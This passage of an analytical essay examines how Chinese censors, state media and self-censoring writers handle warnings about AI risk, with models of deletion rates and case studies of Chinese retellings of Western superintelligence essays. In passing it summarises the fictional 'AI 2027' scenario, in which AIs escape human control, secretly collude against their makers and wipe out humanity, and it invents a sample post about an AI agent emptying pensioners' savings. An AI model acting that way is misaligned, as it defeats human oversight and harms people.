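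| What the content does with the warning | Ignores it | Answers it or attacks its author | Reports it in official terms, or leaves it out |
| What to look for | A jump in unrelated posts when people begin discussing the warning | The author's name, a quotation, a counterclaim | The same story or wording in many outlets |
| Effect on someone who hasn't heard the warning | Less likely to come across it | Learns that it exists | Learns the official version, or nothing |

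Scripted news articles, which officials write and newspapers reprint almost unchanged, are an example of agenda-setting. They rose from 7 per cent of front-page articles in Party newspapers in 2012 to 20 per cent in 2021, according to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, which summarises a study by Hannah Waight and colleagues.

Whether an account is disguised doesn't settle whether it is flooding. The commenters who demanded war after the Hague ruling were disguised, but they were arguing, and an openly official account can flood a platform with songs and sunsets. Timing matters more, so a researcher should compare the number of unrelated official posts during the discussion with the usual number, and with the same dates in other years if a holiday falls nearby.

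### The replies of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. The essay was therefore partly a geopolitical warning that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world.

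Chinese official bodies and newspapers replied within two days. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the main responses. A Global Times editorial on 13 September called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. The next day China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, described the three executives' calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their proposed coordination to a club that wrote its rules before choosing its guests. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

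China Daily's editorial went beyond insults, arguing that American chip restrictions had failed and pointing to the success of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3. It alleged that Anthropic had called for a slowdown to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes these passages. The editorial also called for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

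The campaign lasted at least until 18 September. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call on AI* (2026) quoted Amodei's central demand, then listed his company's defence contract and political donations as reasons to doubt him. It credited Chinese experts with a sentence about a "silent AI Cold War" that matches one in the newspaper's editorial. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) conceded that safety concerns were legitimate but accused the executives of protecting their market position.

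All of this counts as argument under the test above. The articles named the speakers, quoted them and disputed their motives, so readers learned that prominent Americans wanted AI to slow down. This is almost the reverse of the Zhanggong posts, whose authors avoided controversy and changed the subject.

The replies don't refute the 2017 finding, which concerns posts by government workers posing as ordinary users, not editorials or ministry briefings. The Global Times had answered King's study in much the same way, by repeating its figures and attacking the researchers. Much of the September material was also in English, so it was aimed at least partly at foreigners, including officials preparing for talks between the two governments later that month.

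There are also hints of agenda-setting. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) is a Global Times article that People's Daily Online, the Party's main news site, republished with attribution. One line of argument therefore reached a second outlet, but this is much weaker evidence of agenda-setting than the near-identical scripts in Waight's study.

Two days before Amodei's essay, a Chinese state news site carried a Global Times report that researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline called this a "doomsday warning" (translated in Cowhig 2026). State media spread an abstract warning in Chinese, then rebutted a proposal that would have restricted Chinese companies. The difference makes sense if officials objected mainly to the restrictions, since they had themselves warned of losing control of AI.

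### Has anyone flooded a discussion of AI danger?

A clear case of flooding would be a sudden rise in cheerful official posts just as users began sharing a frightening story about AI. The press accounts of the September dispute describe no such rise, but they cover editorials and statements and don't count comments on Weibo or Douyin. The Zhanggong emails and the comments on the Hague ruling date from years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether this has happened either.

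The closest claim comes from *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, an article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. It alleges that fake Chinese accounts on X stirred up opposition to data centres in the United States. Even if that is true, those posts took a side in a foreign debate and didn't crowd out a warning in China.

There is no documented case here, but that is only weak evidence that flooding hasn't happened. King's team found disguised posters only because someone leaked the emails. Flooding would also be harder to study for AI than for riots, because the Chinese government has been promoting the use of AI in every industry and officials probably post enthusiastically about it every day. A video of a robot picking fruit could be a response to a scare or a routine post. Researchers could start with Weibo accounts that fit King's two rules and check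 whether they posted much more about AI in September 2026 than in August.

### What flooding predicts

King and colleagues (2017) think the government saves its directed bursts of posts mainly for moments when people might gather. An essay on superintelligence gives people no reason to gather, so officials should feel little need to bury it deliberately. But in Gallagher and Miller's account of the manuals, workers are told to dilute negative comments, and they might do so under any popular article, including one about AI.

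An abstract warning can lose most of its readers even if nobody targets it. Suppose a platform shows a user 50 posts about AI, chosen at random from 1,000, of which 20 are warnings. The chance that she sees no warning is about 36 per cent. If official accounts and companies add 1,000 cheerful posts, the chance rises to about 61 per cent, and if they add 4,000 instead, it reaches 82 per cent, even though all 20 warnings are still online.

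Real platforms favour posts that people like and share rather than choosing at random, which could help a frightening warning or hurt a long and technical one. A warning from an influential account would also avoid much of this crowding, because its followers may see it anyway.

The prediction changes if an AI failure injures people or draws a crowd to a company's offices. The response to the Tianjin explosions suggests that censors would delete posts while comments about the courage of the engineers and rescue workers surged. An abstract warning about AI circulating that week might lose its audience along with the angry posts.

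Studies that only check whether a post is still online, as the 2011 study did, would count a buried warning as having survived. To detect flooding, researchers would need to compare how many people saw the warning with how many saw similar posts in a quiet week.

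## Which AI warnings should survive, theory by theory

Nobody appears to have measured how often Chinese censors delete warnings about AI, so any prediction has to come from how they treat other subjects. The case for expecting abstract warnings to survive runs as follows:

1. Censors remove a post when they expect it, or the event it concerns, to bring people together offline.
2. People who want to come together need something specific to gather around, such as a place, a date, a culprit or a group with a shared complaint.
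3. An abstract warning names none of these.
4. Censors therefore leave abstract warnings up.

The argument has a gap, because censors might also remove a post that could never draw a crowd.

### Do censors care only about gatherings?

The evidence that censors act against gatherings is strong, but it concerns events more than individual posts. King and colleagues point out that plain news of a protest can draw people to it, so such news is hard to separate from a call to join. On this account, an abstract warning is safe more because nobody has gathered over it than because its wording is vague.

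It is harder to show that censors care about nothing else. Pornography and criticism of the censors were already exceptions in 2011, and gloom may now be another. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* describes a campaign that the CAC began in September 2025 against posts that polarise, spread panic, incite hostility or exaggerate negative feelings. A prediction that AI will wipe out humanity could easily count as spreading panic, even if its author criticises nobody and wants no protest.

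The campaign's best-known targets were three influencers. One of them, Hu Chenfeng, was known for material on the cost of living, which is closer to most people's worries than superintelligence. Officials would also struggle to ban the subject of runaway AI outright, because Xi has spoken of "loss of control" and state media have repeated an American "doomsday warning". A popular video made to frighten people is probably at greater risk than an essay. But an author can't rely on seeming harmless, because *Censoring the Small Stuff* describes how censors also remove material with no obvious political meaning.

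### Do people need something specific to gather around?

The idea that people need a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two strangers who have to meet in New York and can't contact each other might both go to Grand Central Station, because each expects the other to think of it. In his slides on WeChat censorship, Fu lists online equivalents: the name of a company in a trade dispute, the date of an event, a person or university accused of sexual harassment, and the details of a call to act.

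Tai and Fu matched censored and surviving articles by account and topic, so those two factors alone probably don't explain why they found that specific articles were more likely to be censored. This supports the premise, but the study shows only what censors remove, not what makes people gather.

An abstract warning by definition names no Chinese actor, but it may still contain more specific terms than the argument assumes, such as OpenAI, an American politician or the date on which a foreign system failed. A warning that names only foreigners can still be removed. Tai and Fu found that censors removed some articles on international trade that disclosed conflicts, even when the message favoured the Chinese government. Fu's example is an article that ironically "thanked" Donald Trump. An abstract warning about "a machine cleverer than us" should therefore be less likely to be removed than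 one about an American laboratory, particularly while the Chinese and American governments are quarrelling over AI.

### Could fear of extinction bring people together?

Someone who believes AI may kill her children has more reason to protest than a villager who lost farmland to a golf course, and if the warning is true, everyone shares her grievance. Abstract warnings of AI danger might therefore mobilise people without naming a place or a culprit.

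The 2011 data allow two rough tests of whether fear alone is enough to get posts censored. Censors deleted posts about the salt rumour that followed the Fukushima accident more heavily than most others in the study. But the burst of posts about China's decision that year to put its own nuclear programme on hold was among the least censored.

Posts about lead poisoning show the same contrast. Parents in Suyang county, Jiangsu, said that battery factories had made their children ill and that hospitals were withholding the test results. Villagers gathered at a factory in January 2011, and censors deleted many of the posts about the case. New official rules on lead caused another burst of posts, but censors deleted few of them.

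In each pair, both bursts concerned the same hazard, and censors concentrated on the one that involved a crowd. The evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on four bursts chosen with the results already known. The two lightly censored bursts also concerned official measures that made the government look responsible.

The salt rumour drew crowds because it gave frightened people something cheap and urgent to do. They didn't need an organiser, and each person who bought salt gave the next a reason to hurry. An essay on superintelligence gives its readers nothing similar to do. A rumour that an AI had broken into a particular bank would give people something to do, because customers could queue to withdraw their savings that afternoon. Censors would probably treat it like the salt rumour even if it blamed nobody.

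Abstract warnings might also work slowly, by persuading people who protest years later. The collective action theory covers only posts about events, so it leaves out these distant effects. If censors started looking further ahead, an abstract warning that had been safe could be censored.

### One warning, written five ways

The invented posts below all warn about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf.

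- Abstract warning: "An AI that handles all our affairs may one day refuse to hand them back."
- Geopolitical warning: "The Communist Party is racing to build AI agents it cannot control, and the whole world will pay for it."
- Grievance warning: "An AI agent emptied the savings of forty pensioners in my mother's building, and the company can't explain why."
- Policy critique: "The ministry told every bank to adopt AI agents and never asked whether anyone could stop them."
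- Call to act: "Meet outside the ministry at nine on Saturday and demand that it ban these agents."

The table gives each theory's prediction on the assumption that nobody has yet gathered over the issue.

| Kind | Collective action | State critique | Targeting of speakers | Friction and flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract warning | Left up | Left up | Left up unless the author is influential | Left up, perhaps with few readers |
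| Geopolitical warning | Left up unless it stirs nationalist protest | Removed | Left up unless the author is influential | Foreign versions hard to reach |
| Grievance warning | At risk, and removed once the victims gather | Left up if it blames only the company | Left up unless the author is influential | Hard to find if anger spreads |
| Policy critique | Left up | Removed | Left up unless the author is influential | Ranked low or crowded out |
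| Call to act | Removed | Removed | Removed if the organiser attracts a following | Removed, or buried under cheerful posts |

The theories all predict that an unknown author's abstract warning will stay up and that a call to act is at risk of removal. Their predictions about the call to act match partly because the invented example attacks a ministry. If its author had instead invited her neighbours to gather and thank the ministry, the state-critique theory would predict that the invitation stays up, but the collective action theory would still predict its removal.

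The predictions about speakers hardly vary with what a warning says, because Gallagher and Miller find that content matters less than who is posting. They argue that the Party allows open debate but limits outsiders' ability to become leaders in their own right. An organiser with a growing following is such an outsider, whatever she is organising. Their data cover reported users, so using them to predict deletion is a guess.

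Roberts counts the removal of posts as one form of friction, so her account of friction and flooding is compatible with almost any pattern of deletion and is not really an alternative to the other explanations. It mainly predicts how many people see the posts that remain.

The collective action and state-critique theories disagree most directly about policy critique. The 2014 study also included posts about a new anti-bribery policy, an investigation of a vice-governor of Sichuan, and a rape case involving the son of a well-known army performer. Some of the posts named national or local leaders, yet censors removed posts on these subjects no more often than posts on other policies.

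King and colleagues also collected 9,850 posts on political reform after the *People's Daily* attacked constitutional government in August 2013, and many that called for competing political parties were still online. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, who studied Chinese microblogs, similarly concluded that the government weighs threats to stability against the value of information from below. The invented policy critique would give officials useful information about a failure in the banks. If its author added that the ministry was careless because nobody could vote it out, she would be attacking one-party rule, which *Dilemma of Criticism* found riskier.

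The theories' predictions reverse for grievance warnings. The pensioners' post criticises no official, so under the state-critique theory censors have no reason to remove it. But it identifies forty people in one building who have lost money to the same company and could gather within an hour. A grievance can be safer to post about when it is narrower. Censors reacted strongly to the anger over lead poisoning, but did little about a burst of posts on the compensation paid to the family of Qian Yunhui, a village leader whom a truck had crushed to death after he led a campaign over seized land. King and colleagues explain that money for one family was much less likely to cause unrest than his death had been.

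The theories also make different predictions about geopolitical warnings, though the contrast is less clear. The invented warning insults the Party, so the state-critique theory predicts that censors will remove it. The collective action theory gives no reason to remove it unless it provokes the kind of nationalist anger that has led to protests before.

### What the 2011 rates imply

In 2011 censors removed about 10 per cent of posts on policy and prices and about 80 per cent of posts on three collective action events. If those rates applied to 1,000 abstract warnings:

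**posted in ordinary discussion: 1,000 × (1 − 0.10) = 900 stay up**

**posted about a protest: 1,000 × (1 − 0.80) = 200 stay up**

This illustration uses 2011 data and is not a forecast, since none of the posts behind the rates were warnings about AI. An abstract warning would count as being about a protest only if it referred to the protest, for example as a comment under a video of the pensioners outside the company's office. A warning on an unrelated page that day should be as likely to survive as on any other day.

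If some of the warnings refer to a protest and the rest don't, the formula becomes:

**number left up = 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.7 × share posted about a protest)**

If one warning in ten refers to a protest, 830 stay up, compared with 550 if half do. The next table shows how much these numbers depend on the removal rate we use.

| Removal rate and where it comes from | Left up out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 3%, the low end of the usual rate outside bursts in 2011 | 970 |
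| 10%, posts on policy and prices in 2011 | 900 |
| 21%, neutral posts about Xi's visit to the bun restaurant in 2013 | 790 |
| 30 to 50%, the 10% rate plus the increase of 20 to 40 points in the 2013 experiment | 500 to 700 |
| 80%, posts about three collective action events in 2011 | 200 |

The row that combines two studies is the least certain, because the experiment's starting rate may have been higher than 10 per cent. If it was, 200 could be too pessimistic for warnings about an ordinary protest.

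Removal rates may be lower still on WeChat. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) found that censors removed a smaller share of posts from public accounts there than other studies had reported for Chinese social media, though its sample was not random. But *Managing Digital Contention in China* describes shrinking room for dissent under Xi, so rates from 2011 may understate the risk now. Nobody can say which of these two adjustments is larger for AI warnings.

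### What a surviving post can prove

Suppose we find an abstract warning that has been online for a month. To see whether it supports one theory over another, we can calculate a likelihood ratio:

**likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if theory A is true ÷ chance of the observation if theory B is true**

In the next table, a ratio above 1 favours the collective action theory (theory A), a ratio below 1 favours the state-critique theory (theory B), and a ratio of 1 favours neither. All the percentages are assumptions based loosely on the 2011 rates. They are 90 per cent for posts that a theory says are safe and 20 per cent for posts it says censors will remove.

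| Post found online | Chance of survival, collective action theory | Chance of survival, state-critique theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract warning | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Call to act against a ministry | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Policy critique, with no gathering | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Grievance against a company, after victims gather | 20% | 90% | 0.22 |

We can't tell which theory is right when the abstract warning survives, because both predict that it probably will. If the author is unknown, the other theories also predict that the warning will stay up. Somebody who collected hundreds of surviving essays on superintelligence would learn that censors tolerate such essays, but not why.

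A surviving policy critique favours the collective action theory. If the two theories started out equally likely, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 would raise the probability of the collective action theory to 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82 per cent. A deleted policy critique would be even stronger evidence for the state-critique theory, because the chance of deletion is 10 per cent under the collective action theory and 80 per cent under the state-critique theory, a ratio of one to eight.

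These ratios depend on how strong a version of the state-critique theory we test. Gueorguiev and Malesky give reason to think that uninvited criticism is riskier than King's average suggests, though perhaps only moderately. If censors removed 20 per cent of critical posts instead of 80, a surviving critique would have a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, and one example would be very weak evidence against the theory.

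We also have to choose the post before we know what happened to it. Suppose ten people publish the same policy critique and censors remove each copy with 80 per cent probability. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the removal rate were 10 per cent, at least one would almost certainly survive. Finding a surviving copy on Weibo afterwards therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, not the 4.5 we would get if a post chosen in advance survived. A screenshot of one surviving complaint about AI policy is weak evidence for the same reason.

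We also can't simply multiply the ratios from many posts. For ten surviving critiques chosen in advance, multiplying would give a ratio of 3.4 million to one in favour of the collective action theory. But if all ten appeared on the same platform during the same scandal, one instruction to the censors could have been the reason they all survived.

Abstract warnings help distinguish the two theories when people post them about a protest, because the collective action theory predicts that censors will remove most of them and the state-critique theory predicts that they will stay up. A deleted abstract warning in a thread about the pensioners would favor the collective action theory eight to one, under the same assumed rates.

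### A study that could decide

The best test would compare different kinds of warning about the same event, using posts that researchers had copied before censors could remove them. Suppose an AI agent really did lose the savings of forty pensioners. Researchers could then:

1. Collect every public post about the scandal within minutes of its appearance, together with posts about AI in general. WeChat would need special treatment, because search engines don't index its articles. Fu and his colleagues solved this by running the app on simulated devices and collecting articles automatically.
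2. Return to each post repeatedly for at least two weeks. Censors do most of their deleting within a day, but King's team saw a few deletions after more than five days.
3. Ask two people to sort the posts into the five kinds without knowing which ones censors had removed. They should also record whether each post praises or blames the state, how many followers its author has, and whether an official consultation is open.
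4. Compare removal rates within the scandal, first before the victims gather and then afterwards.
5. Check each post from a second account and record its views and search ranking, since a platform can hide a post without deleting it.

If the state-critique theory is right, censors will remove critical posts more often than supportive ones even before anyone gathers. The collective action theory predicts that censors will remove both at similar rates until people gather, then remove both much more often. If censors mainly target speakers, an author's follower count should predict removal among posts of the same kind. If they rely on friction, posts should stay online but lose readers.

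Comparing posts within one event matters because events differ in many ways. If censors removed more policy critiques during a bank scandal than abstract warnings in a quiet month, the scandal could explain the whole difference.

Smaller differences in removal rates take more posts to detect. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. By that standard, they would need roughly 200 posts of each kind to tell a removal rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but only a handful to tell 10 per cent from 80. Posts about one scandal may all depend on the same decision, however, so several scandals would be far better than one very large one.

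Researchers could save time by using the program that King and colleagues used to compare critics with supporters, rather than sorting thousands of posts by hand. King's team tested it on 1,000 posts about the labour strikes of 2010. After training on 100 hand-sorted posts, it accurately estimated what share of the other 900 belonged to each category. That would be enough to compare the five kinds of warning, but the program doesn't label individual posts, so researchers would still have to label each one to study the influence of particular authors.

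This design would miss posts that platforms blocked before publication, as they did with about a quarter of the submissions in the 2013 experiment. A new experiment could measure how many posts are blocked this way, but users must register under their real names, so any volunteer who posted a call to gather would be easy to identify. Researchers could instead ask users for copies of their rejected posts, though users who had called for a protest would take the greatest risk by sharing them.

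## What happened to Western essays on superintelligence on Chinese platforms

Nobody has run a study like that, but two smaller projects looked at how Chinese outlets and users handled some of the best-known Western essays on superintelligence. In both, most of the Chinese writers passed on the warning that people could lose control of AI, and many shortened or dropped the passages about China.

### Nine Chinese items on "AI 2027"

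"AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, an American company's AI learns to improve itself and escapes human control. The Chinese government gathers the country's AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent, Chinese spies steal an American model, and a Chinese AI betrays its makers by negotiating in secret with an American one. The scenario also includes a coup against the Party.

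Even so, people in mainland China could open the website without a VPN. An analysis from that spring covered nine Chinese items about the scenario, most of them from the first few days after its release.

| Where it appeared | What it was | What happened to the China material |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat, then Sina Finance and The Paper | Article by the WeChat account AI Era | Removed from the timeline |
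| Zhihu | Discussion thread, 155,480 views | Discussed openly, often to complain of bias against China |
| Bilibili | Walk-through of the scenario, 105 views | Mostly kept, but without the protests against the government |
| Bilibili | First 46 minutes of a three-hour interview, 844 views | Cut off before the section on the race with China |
| Weibo | Post by an account affiliated with Peking University | One brief mention of the race |
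| Tencent News | Light-hearted post | Reduced to a joke |
| A small personal site | Short summary | Removed |
| Juejin, a site for programmers | Retelling labelled science fiction, 24 views | Kept, including model theft and Taiwan |
| A WordPress blog, possibly run from abroad | Long analysis | Kept, with China called "East Big" |

The AI Era article reached the largest outlets. It appeared on Sina Finance, a major financial site, and on The Paper, which is state-owned. Its timeline ends in December 2027, when an AI called Agent-5 is consolidating its power and humans have only a few months left to control their own future. Whoever edited the timeline kept this ending but removed every entry about China.

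The most faithful retelling was on Juejin. Its author labelled it science fiction and included the theft of American models and the ending in which an AI wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. The label may have protected the post, but so few people had seen it by 18 April that this was hardly tested.

The Bilibili interview is weaker evidence of censorship than it looks. The missing sections include one on the race with China and one on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Someone who only wanted to avoid politics could have kept the section on misalignment. The uploader may have posted only the opening.

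In the walk-through, the presenter covered most of the early episodes that involve China but skipped the protests against the Chinese government in one of the two endings. King's team classified real events, and an imaginary protest in 2030 can't bring people into the streets, so under their theory censors would have little reason to object to the scene the presenter left out.

These nine items also reflect fewer than nine separate decisions. Several give the length of "AI 2027" as 76 pages instead of 71, so some writers must have copied from others. One cautious edit at AI Era could explain why the China material is missing from several of the items.

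The editors' cuts changed the argument as well as the tone. In the original, rivalry between the United States and China pushes both countries to neglect safety even after they see signs of danger. The shortened version left this out, so its readers learned that humans might lose control, but not why governments and companies would keep developing AI despite the risk.

### Four essays and 61 sources

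Calvin Duff carried out a larger study as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and reported it in AI Frontiers in May 2026, in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. He traced "AI 2027" and three other texts in mainland Chinese media. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" argues that the United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" surveys the risks of powerful AI and describes the Chinese Communist Party as one of them.

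| Essay | Chinese sources found | Share mentioning US-China competition | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Not published | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Not published | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | More than 20 | 60% | More than 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | More than 20 | 18% | More than 1 million |
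| All four | 61 | 43% | |

Of the 61 sources, 85 per cent were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's claims, but some still used alarming language. The day after Amodei's essay came out, AI Era called him "gentle and elegant" and told its readers that the power AI offers is also a "sword of Damocles". One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers still discussing where to eat after the front of their car has gone over a cliff.

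All four essays are largely about US-China competition, so the 43 per cent of sources that mentioned it is a low share. Most of the writers who mentioned it did so in passing. The gap between 60 per cent for one essay and 18 per cent for another is unlikely to be chance, even with only about 20 sources per essay, although copying between outlets makes the numbers less reliable than they seem. If no source covered more than one essay, the published rates imply that about half of the sources on the other two essays mentioned the competition.

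Part of the gap probably comes from how the texts are structured. "AI 2027" tells the story of a race between two countries, so removing either one means rebuilding the plot. "The Adolescence of Technology" covers several risks in turn, so an editor can drop the one about China and hardly anyone will notice. Amodei's passage on China is also more dangerous to publish. He names the Party as the most likely route to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare", whereas "AI 2027" mostly shows China as a competitor that is behind.

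Duff describes several ways of softening that passage. One technology account wrote about misuse of AI "for seizing power" without saying who would misuse it. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published an almost complete translation that kept Amodei's general argument about authoritarian misuse but omitted the one paragraph that singles out the Party.

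Writers still had some room to mention geopolitics if they blamed nobody in China. Yu (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Existential Risk to Humanity and Frontier AI"), a column that Sina Finance published in August, relies heavily on Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". Yu, a fund manager, calls superintelligence that escapes control an especially urgent threat to human survival and insists this is not scaremongering. The column presents great powers as rivals that may cut corners, with American export controls on chips as the example, but leaves out Aschenbrenner's case for American dominance. Yu even proposes policies, including limits on the largest deployments and tracking of advanced chips, but does not accuse any ministry of failing to adopt them.

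The 2025 analysis found few views and little discussion outside the Zhihu thread, and suggested that censors had ignored the posts as unable to mobilise anybody. Duff, who had another year of coverage to draw on, estimates that more than a million people read about "AI 2027", which complicates that explanation. Most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Views are not the same as readers, so the estimate is uncertain, but the subject is no longer obscure. Its audience is still small for a country with over a billion internet users.

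### Who left the passages out

The passages may be missing because authors were frightened or thought readers would be bored, because editors were cautious, or because officials ordered them left out. Each cause would leave different traces.

An official instruction, like the 2023 order about the band Slap, should produce fairly uniform results. But 43 per cent of the sources mentioned the competition and the rest did not, and anyone in China who could read English could still open the original essays. Duff therefore thinks individual contributors or editors made most of the cuts. That seems right for the sample as a whole but is less certain for The Paper, which is state-owned and could have received guidance that technology bloggers did not.

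Audience taste explains some of the pattern. Duff suggests that Chinese readers of technology news care more about new capabilities than about diplomacy, which would help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy", an essay about deterrence, attracted only six sources. But the China material in "AI 2027" did interest Zhihu users. Many objected to it, and one asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when so many of the company's employees were Chinese immigrants. Taste also can't explain why a publisher would translate nearly all of a very long essay but drop one paragraph.

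The substitutions are the best evidence for self-censorship, which means leaving something out before anyone orders its removal, for fear of deletion or punishment. Replacing "CCP" with "large state entities" makes the sentence vaguer without shortening it or making it more interesting to readers who find geopolitics dull. The main advantage is that it avoids a word that keyword filters and reviewers look for. "East Big" may serve the same purpose, although Chinese internet users also use it as a joking name for their country.

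An editor's caution is hard to separate from an author's, because an editor who cuts a paragraph to protect the company is censoring for the same reason as a blogger who wants to keep an account. Sina Finance, Wall Street News, the investors' site Xueqiu and the *21st Century Business Herald* each covered all four essays, so their articles could be compared. If an outlet has a policy, it should have cut the same kind of passage whoever wrote the article, but if authors decide, the cuts should differ between articles. Nobody has published that comparison.

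Self-censorship is the best overall explanation for the cuts, with taste as a second cause. The authors may have been wrong about what censors would remove. The franker posts stayed up, which suggests that some were.

### A DeepSeek researcher breaks off

Self-censorship is normally invisible because the author never writes the sentence. But in a September 2026 essay on his WeChat blog, Liu Shengyu marked the place where he stopped. Liu works at DeepSeek, where he writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. The essay's title translates roughly as "I have to bury my talent in yesterday". Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, written for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

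Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. His own work helps bring that about by making DeepSeek's models faster, but he sees no point in stopping when other companies would continue. He thinks society may end up at one of two extremes, communism or the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which corporations hold power and most people live badly. Under communism, he writes, productive forces are liberated and living standards rise. He then drops the subject, explaining in brackets that "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise".

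Liu has no such worry about the other extreme, in which a tiny minority uses the best AI to approach "machine ascension" while everyone else makes do with weak systems. He writes that people are fixated on destroying themselves, and compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. So Liu guessed that AI that surpasses people was safer to discuss than the political system China officially aims to build.

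Communism is the risky part, even though it is the Party's declared goal, because any longer description of a communist future invites readers to compare it with the China they live in. The Party also reserves the right to interpret its own theory, so a blogger's version of communism could easily contradict official values by accident. In the leaked essay database, essays that contradicted official values were more likely to be removed.

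The evidence is limited. Liu is one author, the remark may be half a joke, and although the word itself got through, we don't know whether a longer passage would have been blocked.

Some people who retold his essay were more careful than he was. DoNews' *我希望革我自己命的人是我自己* ("I want the one who overthrows me to be myself") describes the hopeful future as one in which productive forces are greatly liberated, and omits the word "communism". A shorter news item, *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (Yang Liang, 2026), mentions the 2077 extreme but not the communist one. In South Korea, *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (Park, 2026) names communism openly. The news item is weak evidence, because a short summary has to leave something out. The DoNews article is stronger evidence, because it describes the communist future under another name.

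Yang Liang reported that the essay had more than 100,000 reads on WeChat and reached first place on Zhihu's list of popular topics. Gallagher and Miller suggest that platforms treat influential speakers most harshly, and Liu had suddenly become one. Yet the essay was still online on 18 September, and Zhang found sympathetic coverage of it in the state-owned business outlet Yicai.

That tells us little about how a less convenient essay would fare, because Liu praised a Chinese company and attacked an American one in the same week that the Global Times was also attacking it. NetEase's *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), an article from the news site Guancha, quotes a commentator who says that China's models have begun to hit back at Anthropic through an engineer rather than the publicity department. Liu posted a note on 15 September saying that he had mainly wanted to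 say goodbye to writing kernels by hand, and that the views were his own and not his employer's.

Reactions to the essay also suggest that Duff's picture of a sympathetic audience is already out of date. In January AI Era admired Amodei's manner. By September, according to Zhang, users on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu (a lifestyle and discussion app) were freely dismissing his warnings as alarmist and calling his company "techno-fascist". People may stop reading a warning when they no longer trust its author, even if it stays online.

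### The articles that neither study could find

The main flaw in both studies is that they collected only articles that were still online. If censors had already removed the bolder ones, the researchers would have found only the careful ones and might have concluded that Chinese authors avoid the subject. Their results would depend on the share of published articles that mentioned the competition (M), the share of those that censors removed (d₁), and the share of the other articles that censors removed (d₂).

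**share of surviving articles that mention it = M × (1 − d₁) ÷ [M × (1 − d₁) + (1 − M) × (1 − d₂)]**

If censors removed nothing, Duff's 43 per cent would be the true rate at which authors mentioned the competition. But the figure would also be 43 per cent if 70 per cent of authors mentioned it and censors removed 71 per cent of their articles and 10 per cent of the other articles. Out of every 100 published articles, about 20 that mention the competition and 27 that don't would survive, and 20 out of 47 is 43 per cent. Authors would then have published about 129 articles, of which Duff could have found 61.

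These invented numbers show that Duff's figure is compatible with no censorship or a great deal of it. The 85 per cent figure for neutral coverage has the same weakness. Perhaps Chinese authors rarely take sides on superintelligence, or perhaps censors had already deleted the articles urging panic by the time he looked.

The 2025 analysts concentrated on items published in the first days after the scenario's release, but they may not have collected each one as soon as it appeared. Censors do most of their deleting within a day, so even a search made a few days later would have missed most of the deleted items. It helps a little that the Juejin post was still up on 18 April, 13 days after publication. Anyone could now check which of the nine items' addresses still work.

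Both studies also relied on search, so the researchers would have missed any post that a platform hid from search results or showed only to its author.

This problem doesn't affect some of the findings. A censor who deletes whole articles can't remove a single paragraph from a translation, so the gap in Wall Street News's version of Amodei's essay was there when the company published it. The same reasoning applies to AI Era's timeline and the phrase "large state entities". We can therefore be confident that writers and editors cut material about China before publication. We can't tell from the studies how many others kept such material and had their whole article deleted.

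Censors probably knew about the six sources with more than 100,000 views and the Zhihu threads with nearly 200,000 and 280,000, and evidently tolerated them. This is good evidence that a warning about loss of control can stay up even when many people read it, but it doesn't show how often that happens or which theory is right.

### Whether official warnings provide cover

A simpler explanation for the tolerance may be that Chinese officials have issued the same abstract warnings themselves. If so, the fear of gatherings has nothing to do with it. A censor who removes a post about runaway AI would be removing something close to what the President has said. One way to test this explanation is to look at the dates.

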